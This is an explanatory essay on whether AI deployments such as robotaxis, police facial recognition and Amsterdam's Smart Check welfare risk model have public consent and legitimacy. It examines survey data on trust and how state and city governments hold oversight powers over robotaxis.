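# What happens to oversight when AI is deployed faster than the public consents

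## Consent, legitimacy and oversight: the terms and the three technologies

Companies, police forces and welfare offices have deployed AI systems that many of the people affected distrusted or had no say in. Three examples are robotaxis, police facial recognition and welfare risk scoring. Robotaxis carry paying passengers with no human driver inside. Risk scoring ranks benefit claimants by estimated likelihood of fraud or error so that officials can choose whom to investigate.

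Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to score welfare applications for risk. In March 2022 the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients, told the city that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. The city went ahead, scored nearly 1,600 applications in a 2023 pilot, and cancelled the project that November because the model was biased and no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed a closer look. The source is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

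### Trust, acceptance, consent and legitimacy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trusting someone as relying on them to be competent and willing to do something, while being open to betrayal if they are not. Acceptance is the behaviour of using a technology, or at least putting up with it. Public consent is agreement given through a recognised route, such as a vote, a statute, a consultation that affects the decision or an informed individual choice. Legitimacy is the belief, among people subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully.

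Trust, acceptance, public consent and legitimacy can each exist without the other three, as a robotaxi service in one city can illustrate. A software engineer gives the service only trust. She readily crosses in front of the cars because she trusts the company to build them well, but nobody asked her about them, she thinks a private firm has no right to take over the streets, and she campaigns to have them removed. A night-shift nurse who dislikes everything about the cars, but rides in them because the buses have stopped, gives the service only acceptance. There is only public consent if the state legislature authorised the cars by statute years ago but residents fear them, obstruct them and regard the statute as an imposition. A retired bus driver grants the service only legitimacy if he believes the city's transport office is entitled to license whatever it likes, but distrusts the cars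 and joins the protests, and no law or vote ever covered them.

Amsterdam's consultation fell short of public consent because the Participation Council answered no to the main question and its answer had no effect. The city did change the model in response to the council's comments, cutting the number of variables and dropping age.

Philosophers also use "legitimacy" in another sense, and much of the argument about AI depends on the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a descriptive concept, which concerns what people believe about authority, from a normative one, which concerns whether the authority is justified. The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic descriptive account. The political theorist David Beetham later amended it, arguing that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs", that is, when it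 meets the standards for rightful rule held by the people under it. A system has a legitimacy deficit, in the descriptive sense, when many of the people it exercises power over do not accept that anyone properly authorised it.

### Performance, popularity and authority

Regulators usually ask whether an AI system is safe and accurate. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that even a good answer leaves open who was entitled to choose the system's objectives. Work on "alignment", which means getting a system to pursue the right objectives safely, cannot settle that question, so a perfectly benevolent AI could still face a legitimacy crisis.

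Abiri's main evidence is social media. The platforms succeeded in giving far more people the means to publish and organise, but the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should decide what everyone sees. Meta's response included an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about content. Abiri grants that such procedures make moderation less arbitrary, but they address how Meta uses its power and do not explain why it should have that power. The same problem arises in government when an agency automates a decision and the person affected loses the explanation or appeal that used to come with it.

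The proposed remedy is law, which can be "thin" or "thick". "Thin" legality means published, stable rules that officials apply consistently. Abiri cites a survey in China in which thin legality alone, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, raised the perceived legitimacy even of online censorship, though by less than signs of fair treatment did. "Thick" legality also requires that the political community make the rules, that people can follow the reasons given, and that they have a real chance to contest decisions. Thin legality alone risks what Abiri calls "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations publish policies and hold consultations that constrain nobody.

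The history of social media is good evidence for the distinction between performance and authority, but weaker evidence for Abiri's forecast that systems without recognised authority end in backlash and become ungovernable. The large platforms have kept their users and most of their power, so a legitimacy deficit can apparently last a long time.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, agree that performing well does not give anyone authority. In their example, someone with an excellent investment record would manage a spendthrift friend's money better than the friend does, but is still not entitled to manage it. They would object, though, to judging legitimacy by what the public believes. Someone who calls police facial recognition illegitimate is making a claim about the police, which an opinion poll cannot refute. Public beliefs can also be badly wrong.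 Enron and Volkswagen both had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think such errors are especially likely with automated systems, partly because of "embeddedness", people's tendency to stop re-examining an institution once it has become part of daily life. Taebi, in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, similarly warns policymakers that attending only to acceptance can hide ethical problems in a risky technology.

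*Legitimacy as Affirmation* argues, by contrast, that citizens who affirm a state in effect license it to use coercive power against them, so their attitudes carry more moral weight than most theorists allow. The argument concerns states, though, and tolerating a company's cars is very different from affirming one's government.

Both senses of "legitimacy" are useful. People protest, vote and sue according to what they believe, so the descriptive sense helps to predict what will happen to a technology and its regulators. It can't be used to show that the result was right. A fall in complaints about facial recognition would reflect public opinion, but the police might have no better claim to use it than before.

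Individual consent rarely provides the missing legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt require it to be informed and voluntary, but a benefit claimant can't freely refuse when there is no other welfare office to go to. They see more promise in democratic authorisation, and use insurance to answer the worry that voters cannot judge technical questions. Legislatures and regulators decide who may sell insurance and under what constraints, while insurers set individual premiums.

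### The four powers of oversight

Someone must be able to enforce such an arrangement. Oversight consists of the powers to authorise a system, obtain information about it, stop it and compensate those it harms. Different bodies often hold different powers, and a body with only one may achieve little. For example, a regulator that can suspend a permit but sees only the data a company chooses to send may suspend it too late or for the wrong reason.

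In Amsterdam, the Participation Council held none of the four in full. City staff presented their plans to it, and it could give advice. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and one member, Elisabeth IJmker, told the Pulitzer Center reporters that the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, had the power to stop the pilot and used it.

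Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that to challenge such decisions, outsiders need the capacity to organise, a separation of powers, and information that does not come from the body they are challenging. Consultations run by AI companies tend not to meet these conditions, because the company chooses which questions are open and judges which recommendations are feasible. People who lack a formal power to challenge a decision sometimes improvise one, like the activists Cohen and Suzor mention who put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars in San Francisco.

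Oversight is nominal when rules or reviewers exist but lack the information, time or power to change outcomes. Nominal oversight is hard to detect from the statute alone, because the statute may list all four powers.

### How the three technologies work, and who decides to use them

**Robotaxi permits.** In California a company may not deploy driverless cars on public roads until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves its application. The company must first test with a safety driver and then without one, covering at least 50,000 miles at each stage for ordinary cars, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Under the rule itself, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must then submit crash and hard-braking records and a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence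 that the vehicle is safe. It must also name the places and conditions the cars are built for, certify that they cannot drive themselves outside those limits, and prove that it could pay damages for injury, death or damage to property. Once the cars are running, the DMV can demand more information, limit the fleet's size, speed or operating area, and suspend the permit. Police can issue a notice when a car breaks a traffic law, and the company then has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). On paper, then, the state holds all four powers. Cities have very little power. Local emergency officials can order the cars out of a danger zone, but a mayor cannot refuse them entry. In September 2026 San Diego's council voted unanimously to ask the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate,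 according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026).

**Facial recognition** software converts a face in an image into a set of numbers, called a template, and calculates how closely that template resembles others. In live use, cameras in a street or station scan everyone who passes and compare each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the software alerts an officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. Retrospective use starts from a stored image, such as a frame from a shop's security camera. The software searches a database, often of custody photographs, and returns the closest matches for an investigator to assess. Live scanning covers so many uninvolved people that even a low error rate can produce wrongful stops. A retrospective search can return a convincing lookalike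 when the real suspect is not in the database. Retrospective searches are also much less visible, since a person whose photograph came up may never learn of it. Unless a legislature or city council has made specific rules, the police commonly decide for themselves to adopt either kind, under general powers and internal policy.

**Welfare risk scores.** Smart Check's developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to find statistical links between features of an application and the errors investigators had found. The model then used 15 characteristics of each new applicant, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, to calculate a score. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model labelled each application "research-worthy" or not, and an enforcement employee checked the result. If an application was investigated, investigators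 could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced, and payments might be delayed. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, but past investigations reflect the habits of the people who conducted them, and a model can reproduce those habits through other variables. The city administration itself decided to build and test Smart Check, with approval from its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte.

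*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power (2025)* claims that governments and firms routinely deploy algorithmic systems "without legislative authorization, public deliberation, or civic consent". This fits Smart Check fairly well but California's robotaxis poorly, since the DMV acts under a section of the state's Vehicle Code and adopted its 2026 rules after public comment. San Diego objects that this consent came from the state's public rather than the city's.

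### Four possible outcomes

Predictions differ about what follows from a legitimacy deficit. Abiri expects backlash and "regulatory whiplash", which would show up as sudden bans. The embeddedness that Stone and Mittelstadt describe would instead slowly reduce scrutiny as people get used to a system. Industry may also shape the rules in its own favour, or the public may come to accept the system. These are hypotheses that a case can support or contradict.

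| Outcome | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden ban | After an incident or exposure, an authority abruptly halts a use whose authorisation people already disputed, and the halt is wider or longer than the fault itself required | The use continues through a serious incident, or the halt follows conditions set in advance |
| Regulatory capture | Records show that the industry acted to obtain a rule change, and the change serves the industry at the public's expense | Rules tighten over the industry's objections, or officials loosen them for reasons of their own |
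| Weakened oversight | Overseers lose one of the four powers, or keep it without the information, time or authority to use it | Overseers change outcomes: they refuse permits, obtain withheld data, halt systems or secure compensation |
| Consent catches up | After use has begun, the public approves it by a route that could have ended it, and more of the people affected come to see it as rightful | Use grows and complaints fade, but nobody puts the question to the public, or the public answers no |

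A halt alone is not enough to test for a sudden ban, because regulators also ground aircraft that nobody considers illegitimate. Smart Check's end looks abrupt, but it counts mostly against this hypothesis. The city had set two criteria before the pilot, freedom from bias and better detection than caseworkers, and the model failed both. By then, the Participation Council's objection had gone unheeded for 20 months. Still, Groot Wassink explained that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased model, so the prospect of public opposition did play some part. Some halts are moratoriums, which are temporary and may or may not set conditions for a return. These cannot be classified until they end.

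Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. The industry's role is hard to establish, and theorists of capture dispute how to prove it. Rules that please an industry are not enough to show capture. California's 2026 regulations opened the roads to heavy driverless trucks but also gave the police a way to cite driverless cars, so their content alone cannot show who influenced them. Pre-emption, in which a higher level of government removes a lower level's power to make its own rules, is just as ambiguous. It may result from lobbying or from a sincere view that one set of traffic rules should cover a whole state. In either case, a city that can no longer authorise or stop a system has lost oversight, though the higher government may use that power more vigorously than the city did.

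Consent that catches up is the hardest of the four to recognise because it can look just like embeddedness. In both cases people use the technology more and object less. The philosopher John Rawls, interpreting John Locke, distinguished the "originating consent" that sets up an authority from the "joining consent" people give to one that already exists. Late agreement is not suspect in itself, but it is stronger evidence of consent when people could still practically refuse. A referendum on robotaxis is a better test if it is held while a city still has other taxis and late-night buses than after they have gone.

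## Does trust fall as use grows? What the surveys show

Companies put more robotaxis on the road each year, but the commonly reported fall in public trust appears in only some surveys. Whether it appears depends on the place, the wording of the question and the starting year.

### How fast robotaxis have spread

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the clear leader in the United States. It provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 (Oh, Sherwood News). It passed 250,000 in April 2025 and reached 500,000 less than a year later (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). By September 2026 it operated in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its fleet had about 4,000 vehicles that October, and the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple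 its fleet*. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, gives an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

The growth has been less smooth in California, where Waymo must file figures with the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, a record and 50% more than a year earlier. Hubbard links weak ridership in July and August to a pause in freeway service. Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove in the state that quarter. Many residents therefore know the cars only as traffic, and may see them very differently from riders.

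### Distrust is common, but is it growing?

The best evidence of falling trust comes from yearly surveys of about 2,000 people by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that the American Automobile Association (AAA) founded. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* uses a scale of automation from Level 0 to Level 5, which respondents learned about from a short video. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must stay in charge. A Level 4 car drives itself under some conditions, and a Level 5 car does so anywhere at any time.

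Over the seven years, drivers came to trust Level 2 more and Levels 4 and 5 less. They also became less comfortable with the idea of a Level 5 taxi, bus or private car, but more comfortable with a Level 5 train. In 2025, about 81% of drivers were very or extremely concerned that a Level 5 vehicle might malfunction, compared with 47% for Level 2.

Some of the foundation's other results are less clear. The share of drivers who would most like to own a Level 4 or 5 car showed no significant trend. The researchers also compared the early and late answers of 316 people who took part in both periods. Of those who first preferred Level 4 or 5, 57% later chose a lower level, while about half of those who started at Level 0 or 1 later chose a higher one. People at the end of a scale can only move one way, so careless answers alone would produce some drift towards the middle, and the move away from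 Levels 4 and 5 may not reflect disillusionment.

The question about taxis also described a Level 5 vehicle, so drivers were judging a service that nobody offers. Waymo's cars are Level 4 because they work only in approved areas and conditions. The analysis left out people without a driving licence, such as blind people, who may have the most to gain from robotaxis.

The AAA separately surveys drivers about whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. The share who said yes fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December, then rose again after a fatal Uber crash, according to Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*. It was above 70% in Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* gives 55% for 2022 and 68% for 2023, and the radio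 station KQAK reported 61% for 2025. Depending on the first year chosen, fear has risen, fallen or barely changed:

| Starting point | Share afraid then | Change by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | Down 17 points |
| December 2017 | 63% | Down 2 points |
| 2022 | 55% | Up 6 points |
| 2023 | 68% | Down 7 points |

It is also unclear what drivers picture when they hear "self-driving". In AAA's 2023 survey, 22% of Americans expected driver-support systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. Some of the fear may therefore be about Teslas, whose Autopilot needs an attentive driver, rather than about robotaxis.

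Other national polls do not show a steady decline either. In December 2024 YouGov found Americans more enthusiastic about driverless cars, and more willing to try one, than in September 2023, but 54% opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own city and only 32% were in favour. In August 2025 about 70% of Americans said they would not ride in a robotaxi, much the same as at the start of that summer, during which the services expanded (Molla, 2025, *As Tesla and Google's Waymo move forward with autonomous driving, Americans want guardrails*). When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, 71% expected to feel little or no comfort as passengers in a driverless car, and only 7% expected to feel very or extremely comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Pew warns against comparing these figures directly with those from its 2017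 survey because it has since changed the wording.

British opinion looks just as settled. In an older YouGov poll, 73% of Britons said they would be uncomfortable as a passenger in a self-driving car. In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* again put the uneasy share at 73%, the highest of the eight countries, though the two questions may have differed. The figure was lower in October 2025, when YouGov offered more detailed answers. In that poll, 59% of Britons said they would not be comfortable in any situation, and 22% said they would be comfortable only in good weather.

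Together, the polls are much stronger evidence of widespread, persistent distrust than of declining trust. A legitimacy deficit doesn't require trust to fall, since a company can expand while most people continue to distrust it. But the polls are only indirect evidence of such a deficit. Most of them measure fear, comfort or willingness to ride, which are matters of trust and acceptance. A few ask whether the cars should be allowed, which is a different question from who had the right to allow them.

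Trust and acceptance can move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' general impression of Waymo worsened during 2026, while more of them said they would consider using it. Some people may have become more willing to ride with a company they liked less, or the two changes may have come from different people.

### San Francisco's change of mind

San Francisco has had robotaxis for longer than most cities, and opinion there has moved sharply in their favour. GrowSF, a local political group that supports robotaxis, published two polls asking whether driverless vehicles should be allowed to carry passengers on the city's roads. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that support rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. The 2025 poll covered 802 voters and had a margin of error of 3.5 points,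 so chance cannot explain a change this large.

GrowSF has an interest in the result, but its question was neutral and offered equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable answers. Strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%, and GrowSF concludes that good performance won over the most vocal critics, but the two polls can't show which individuals changed their minds or why. The starting date matters here too, because 2023 was a year of high fear in the AAA's surveys. A month after the first poll, California suspended Cruise, which was then Waymo's main rival in the city, so voters in 2023 and 2025 were judging different fleets.

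In a later San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings, according to the newspaper's article, which the trade magazine Mass Transit republished in May 2026. The apparent drop from GrowSF's 67% is probably an effect of wording, because GrowSF offered no "mixed" answer and someone with mixed feelings may still want the cars allowed. In the Chronicle's poll, moderates were favourable by 54% to 10%, while progressives leaned slightly against, by 30% to 25%.

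Favourable views outnumbered hostile ones in the Chronicle's poll, even though it came after power cuts in December 2025, when hundreds of Waymo cars stopped at intersections because they could not cope without traffic lights. Both polls came before July 4, 2026, when stalled Waymo cars added to the gridlock around the city's celebrations. Mayor Daniel Lurie responded by asking the state for tighter rules during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic chaos* (2026). *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes growing public scrutiny of the cars after the jams and the power cuts.

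The evidence from after July is less direct. California ridership reached its record in September, and in October *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported a modest national increase in openness to robotaxis. Neither is enough to establish what San Franciscans now think. Ridership counts only customers, so it leaves out others affected by the service, such as bus passengers stuck behind a stalled Waymo.

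San Francisco is the best evidence so far that the public can come to consent to a technology already in use, but the evidence is incomplete because residents have never had a binding vote on whether to keep the service. A poll found 67% support, which suggests how a referendum might go, but a company or regulator can ignore a poll.

Waymo also operates in Los Angeles, which helps show how far San Francisco's experience generalises. Researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 county residents between February and May 2026. Only 9% considered driverless taxis safe from accidents, and 5% had used one in the past year, according to USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines*. But only 12% considered Uber and Lyft safe from accidents, and 27% private cars, so residents seem to think poorly of Los Angeles traffic in general. Still, having driverless taxis on the road had not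 persuaded most residents that they were safe.

### Can riding change national opinion?

Support could rise a great deal in San Francisco while national opinion hardly moved, because so few Americans have ridden in a robotaxi. Suppose that 5% of adults have taken a ride, that each ride-taker's opinion shifted as much as San Francisco's did, and that everyone else's stayed the same. The national change in net support would be

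0.05 × 45 = 2.25 points.

In many national polls, a change that small could not be told apart from sampling error. If 10% had ridden, the effect would still be only 4.5 points.

The share of people who have ridden in a driverless car is uncertain. Pew's figure is 5%, but Gallup found about 10% in autumn 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Most Americans Believe Driverless Cars Are Coming*. The share who have ever ridden in one can't halve in a few months, so the polls must differ in their samples or in what respondents took "driverless" to mean. Some may have counted a trip in a Tesla with a driver behind the wheel.

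A larger survey makes it possible to repeat the calculation with measured opinions. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, report on 8,567 adults surveyed in February and March 2026, of whom about 7% had ridden. Among riders, 72% said they would be comfortable alone in a self-driving car, compared with 21% of everyone else. Weighting each group by its size gives

0.07 × 72 + 0.93 × 21 ≈ 24.6%,

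which almost matches the 24.7% in the survey. If the riders had felt like everyone else, the national figure would have been 21%. So even if riding caused the whole difference between the two groups, it had raised national comfort by less than four points.

Riding probably did not cause the whole difference. People who already like driverless cars are the most likely to book one. Riders also differ from other people in age, sex and education. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden but only 1.1% of those over 64, and that men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden. Younger people, men and graduates were also more comfortable with the cars in general. The researchers call experience the strongest predictor of comfort, but this is a correlation.

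Comparing places has the same problem as comparing individuals. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports that in a survey of more than 3,000 people, 52% of those living where Waymo operates thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. But Waymo chooses its cities, and YouGov's 2024 poll had already found more support among city residents (40%) than in suburbs (29%) or rural areas (24%). Researchers could get better evidence by surveying the same people before and after a service arrives, along with people in similar cities that have none. They could also give free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and compare the two halves afterwards.

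Exposure may well still have some effect. A resident who never books a ride can watch the cars stop for pedestrians every morning, or hear about them from a colleague. The arithmetic above leaves out these influences, and they could explain why opinion in San Francisco moved so far. But the AAA Foundation's researchers suspect that reports of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes have fed public doubts, and those reports also reach people who live far from any robotaxi. Trust could therefore rise in a few cities while falling in the country as a whole, though none of these surveys tests this explanation directly.

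In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four Americans said that communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation. People who had ridden in a self-driving car were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transportation, but just as likely to want communities to have a say. The survey gives no support to companies that expect familiarity to end demands for local control, like the one San Diego's council made in September 2026.

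People also attach conditions to their approval. Texans supported self-driving vehicles in a June 2026 poll but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies (Ardary, 2026, *Poll*). Toronto residents would accept Waymo's tests only with a human driver behind the wheel (Wilson, 2026, *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*). A poll that asked only whether Toronto should allow Waymo to test its cars could find a majority in favour without showing that their support depends on having a human driver.

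### Facial recognition and welfare algorithms

Even if riding in robotaxis makes people trust them more, the argument that exposure builds trust applies poorly to the other two technologies. Robotaxi passengers choose the ride and get something from it, but people whose faces the police scan or whose benefit claims a model scores usually have no choice and may never find out that it happened.

British evidence suggests that people who know more about these systems sometimes like them less. *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), by Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reviews surveys, public deliberations and interviews, mostly from the UK. It describes a national survey in which graduates and people who felt well informed about technology were less likely than others to consider facial recognition beneficial, and the same was true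 of systems that assess eligibility for welfare. More educated Americans, however, are more comfortable with robotaxis.

This counts against the assumption that the public objects to these systems only because it does not understand them. It does not prove that information causes opposition, because graduates differ from other people in many ways. One plausible explanation is that people who learn about robotaxis tend to learn how the cars avoid crashes, while those who learn about risk scores find out how a score could pick out an innocent person.

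Support also depends heavily on what a system is used for. One member of the Citizens' Biometrics Council, a group of British residents who examined such technologies in depth, thought using biometrics to withdraw money from a bank was "pretty uncontroversial" but had different worries about police identifying people in the street. Asking whether someone supports "facial recognition" therefore mixes several questions. A person can easily approve of using it to unlock a phone or search stored images for a murder suspect, but reject scanning everyone in a shopping street.

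Field Reid and colleagues found consistent concern about AI making decisions with serious consequences for people's lives, including who is eligible for benefits. People wanted to be able to appeal such decisions and wanted an independent regulator with "teeth". Respondents might find Amsterdam's Smart Check more acceptable, because it only flagged applications for investigation rather than deciding who was eligible.

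The review covers research up to October 2023 and describes attitudes at particular moments, so it can't establish whether trust in either technology fell as police forces and welfare offices used it more. The best support for the claim that deployment grows while trust declines is limited and comes from American drivers' views of robotaxis. This evidence doesn't justify extending the claim to the other two technologies.

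### The people whom general polls miss

Field Reid and colleagues also warn that research on AI under-represents the people whom particular systems affect. Even a perfectly representative poll has this problem, because it includes few people from small groups. If 3% of adults receive a certain benefit, a sample of 1,000 will include about 30 of them, and the margin of error for their answers will be roughly plus or minus 18 points. Unless their answers were very lopsided, the pollster could not tell whether most recipients supported or opposed a fraud-detection model. The other 970 respondents, whom the model will never score, could still produce a comfortable majority in favor of it.

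Amsterdam's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients, gives some idea of what such a poll could miss. Its members were not a random sample, so their objection to Smart Check cannot be taken as the view of all claimants. But they had heard the city's plans in detail before they answered, and few poll respondents have.

Polls about police facial recognition also miss some of the people with the most at stake, because those whom the software wrongly matches are too few to show up in a national sample. According to the review, young people and minority ethnic communities hold distinct views about AI, so a national average can hide disagreement between groups that the police stop often and those they rarely stop.

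Robotaxi polls miss people too. Both San Francisco polls covered only voters, and GrowSF's pollsters used only English and Chinese. A Spanish-speaking Uber driver who isn't a citizen could lose their livelihood to Waymo but would not be counted in either the 67% or the 29%.

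## Who decides: robotaxis, cities and higher levels of government

An elected city council can represent residents whom polls miss, but its objection to robotaxis has legal force only where the law gives the council authority over the cars. California and Texas reserve that authority for the state. New York does not allow paid driverless rides, and it is unclear whether Minnesota cities may regulate robotaxis.

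### California: two state permits and no city permit

A robotaxi company in California needs the state DMV's permission to run its cars without a driver, and then the state Public Utilities Commission's permission to carry paying passengers. Cities license taxis, which people can hail in the street, while the commission licenses services that customers book ahead, such as limousines, Uber and Lyft. The commission put robotaxis in the same group as Uber, so they don't need a city taxi license even though they work much like taxis.

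| Body | What it controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Whether, where and in what conditions a car may drive itself; the size of the fleet; suspension of the driving permit | Fares and passenger service |
| Public Utilities Commission | Whether a company may carry the public and charge for it; the company's plan for passenger safety | The technical approval of the car |
| Cities | Street layout, kerbs, policing, and city property such as San Francisco's airport | Whether the cars may operate, how many, and at what hours |

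In 2023 Waymo and Cruise both held DMV permits for San Francisco, but the commission limited which rides they could charge for. Cruise could charge for driverless rides only in parts of the city and only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Waymo could charge only when a safety driver was on board. Both companies asked to sell driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. San Francisco's transport agencies filed formal protests, asking for a more gradual expansion and better data. The fire department had counted more than 50 incidents that year in which driverless cars got in its crews' way, and its chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said the cars were not ready.

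The commission postponed its decision twice. On August 10, after hours of public comment, it approved both requests by three votes to one. John Reynolds, who voted in favour, conceded that there was not yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers, but believed they could make the roads safer. Genevieve Shiroma voted against them because she wanted the companies to explain first how the cars had interfered with emergency crews. San Francisco's later challenges did not stop the expansion.

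So the city had a right to be heard but no vote. California's governor appoints the commissioners, so San Franciscans could hold them to account only through a statewide election. The fire department's complaint also did not fit either permit well, because the DMV had approved the cars' driving and the commission dealt mainly with passengers. The officials' position had support among the city's voters, 51% of whom opposed the service in GrowSF's poll a month later. That October the DMV suspended Cruise, while Waymo kept its permits and grew.

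### San Diego's unanimous request

San Diego's council met the same obstacle in 2026. On September 14, the day of the vote, council members Sean Elo-Rivera and Marni von Wilpert appeared with transport workers, labour leaders and community advocates, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026). They wanted the state to "restore local control", in the words of KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026). Their concerns went beyond jobs. Trevellyan (2026), in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, notes that driverless taxis had been obstructing emergency crews in the preceding months.

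The San Diego City Council's unanimous resolution only made a request and put no duty on Waymo. Giraudet (2026), in *San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles*, calls it a first step. Nothing changed on the street until November, when the state DMV, acting for its own reasons after incidents in roadworks, barred Waymo from California's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. San Diego's transport officials then renewed their demand for local control, citing the ban and a separate incident at a trolley station, according to Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*. The freeway ban does not cover trolley stations, so the city still has to persuade the state to act on those.

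### Minneapolis: a local rule that failed locally

In spring 2026, Minnesota legislators of both parties agreed that the state needed rules for driverless cars, but they disagreed about safety and the effect on the local economy, and no bill passed. Progressives on the Minneapolis City Council then wrote their own ordinance, although it was unclear whether the city had the authority to enforce it. According to MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026), the ordinance would require companies to put a licensed driver in every driverless rideshare vehicle as a safety monitor and pay them at least the minimum wage. It would take effect in October 2027, which supporters said would give the city time to study the subject.

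Council member Robin Wonsley, one of the ordinance's main advocates, argued for it chiefly as protection for rideshare drivers, thousands of whom could lose their work. Waymo objected that it went too far. The ordinance cleared a committee 7 to 4, and the full council approved it on October 1. Mayor Jacob Frey explained his veto the next day (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). The council tried to override him on October 15 but got only seven of the nine votes it needed (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*), with five against (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*).

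Waymo still tests its cars in Minneapolis with people behind the wheel and has no customers there. In the week of the failed override, the council in neighbouring St. Paul asked its planning commission to study the cars and suggest rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protection. Wonsley has promised to try again in Minneapolis.

Frey's spokesperson called the ordinance "a back door ban" and warned that it would tempt the state to pre-empt the city, according to MPR News. "Back door ban" is a fair description, because a company that must pay someone to sit in every car loses most of the reason for removing the driver. Minnesota had passed no such pre-emption, but the prospect of it gave the mayor a reason not to use a power that the city may or may not have. This was also an ordinary local disagreement. Frey and the council both answer to Minneapolis voters but wanted different things,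 so no one could have predicted the city's position on robotaxis just from knowing that the decision was local.

### New York: no vote at all

Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in her 2026 budget to let municipalities outside New York City opt in to robotaxi pilots. The state DMV would have set the terms, and each company would have paid a $1 million fee, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026). She withdrew the proposal on February 19, before either house of the legislature published its response to the budget. Her spokesperson said she had found too little support for it in talks with legislators and others.

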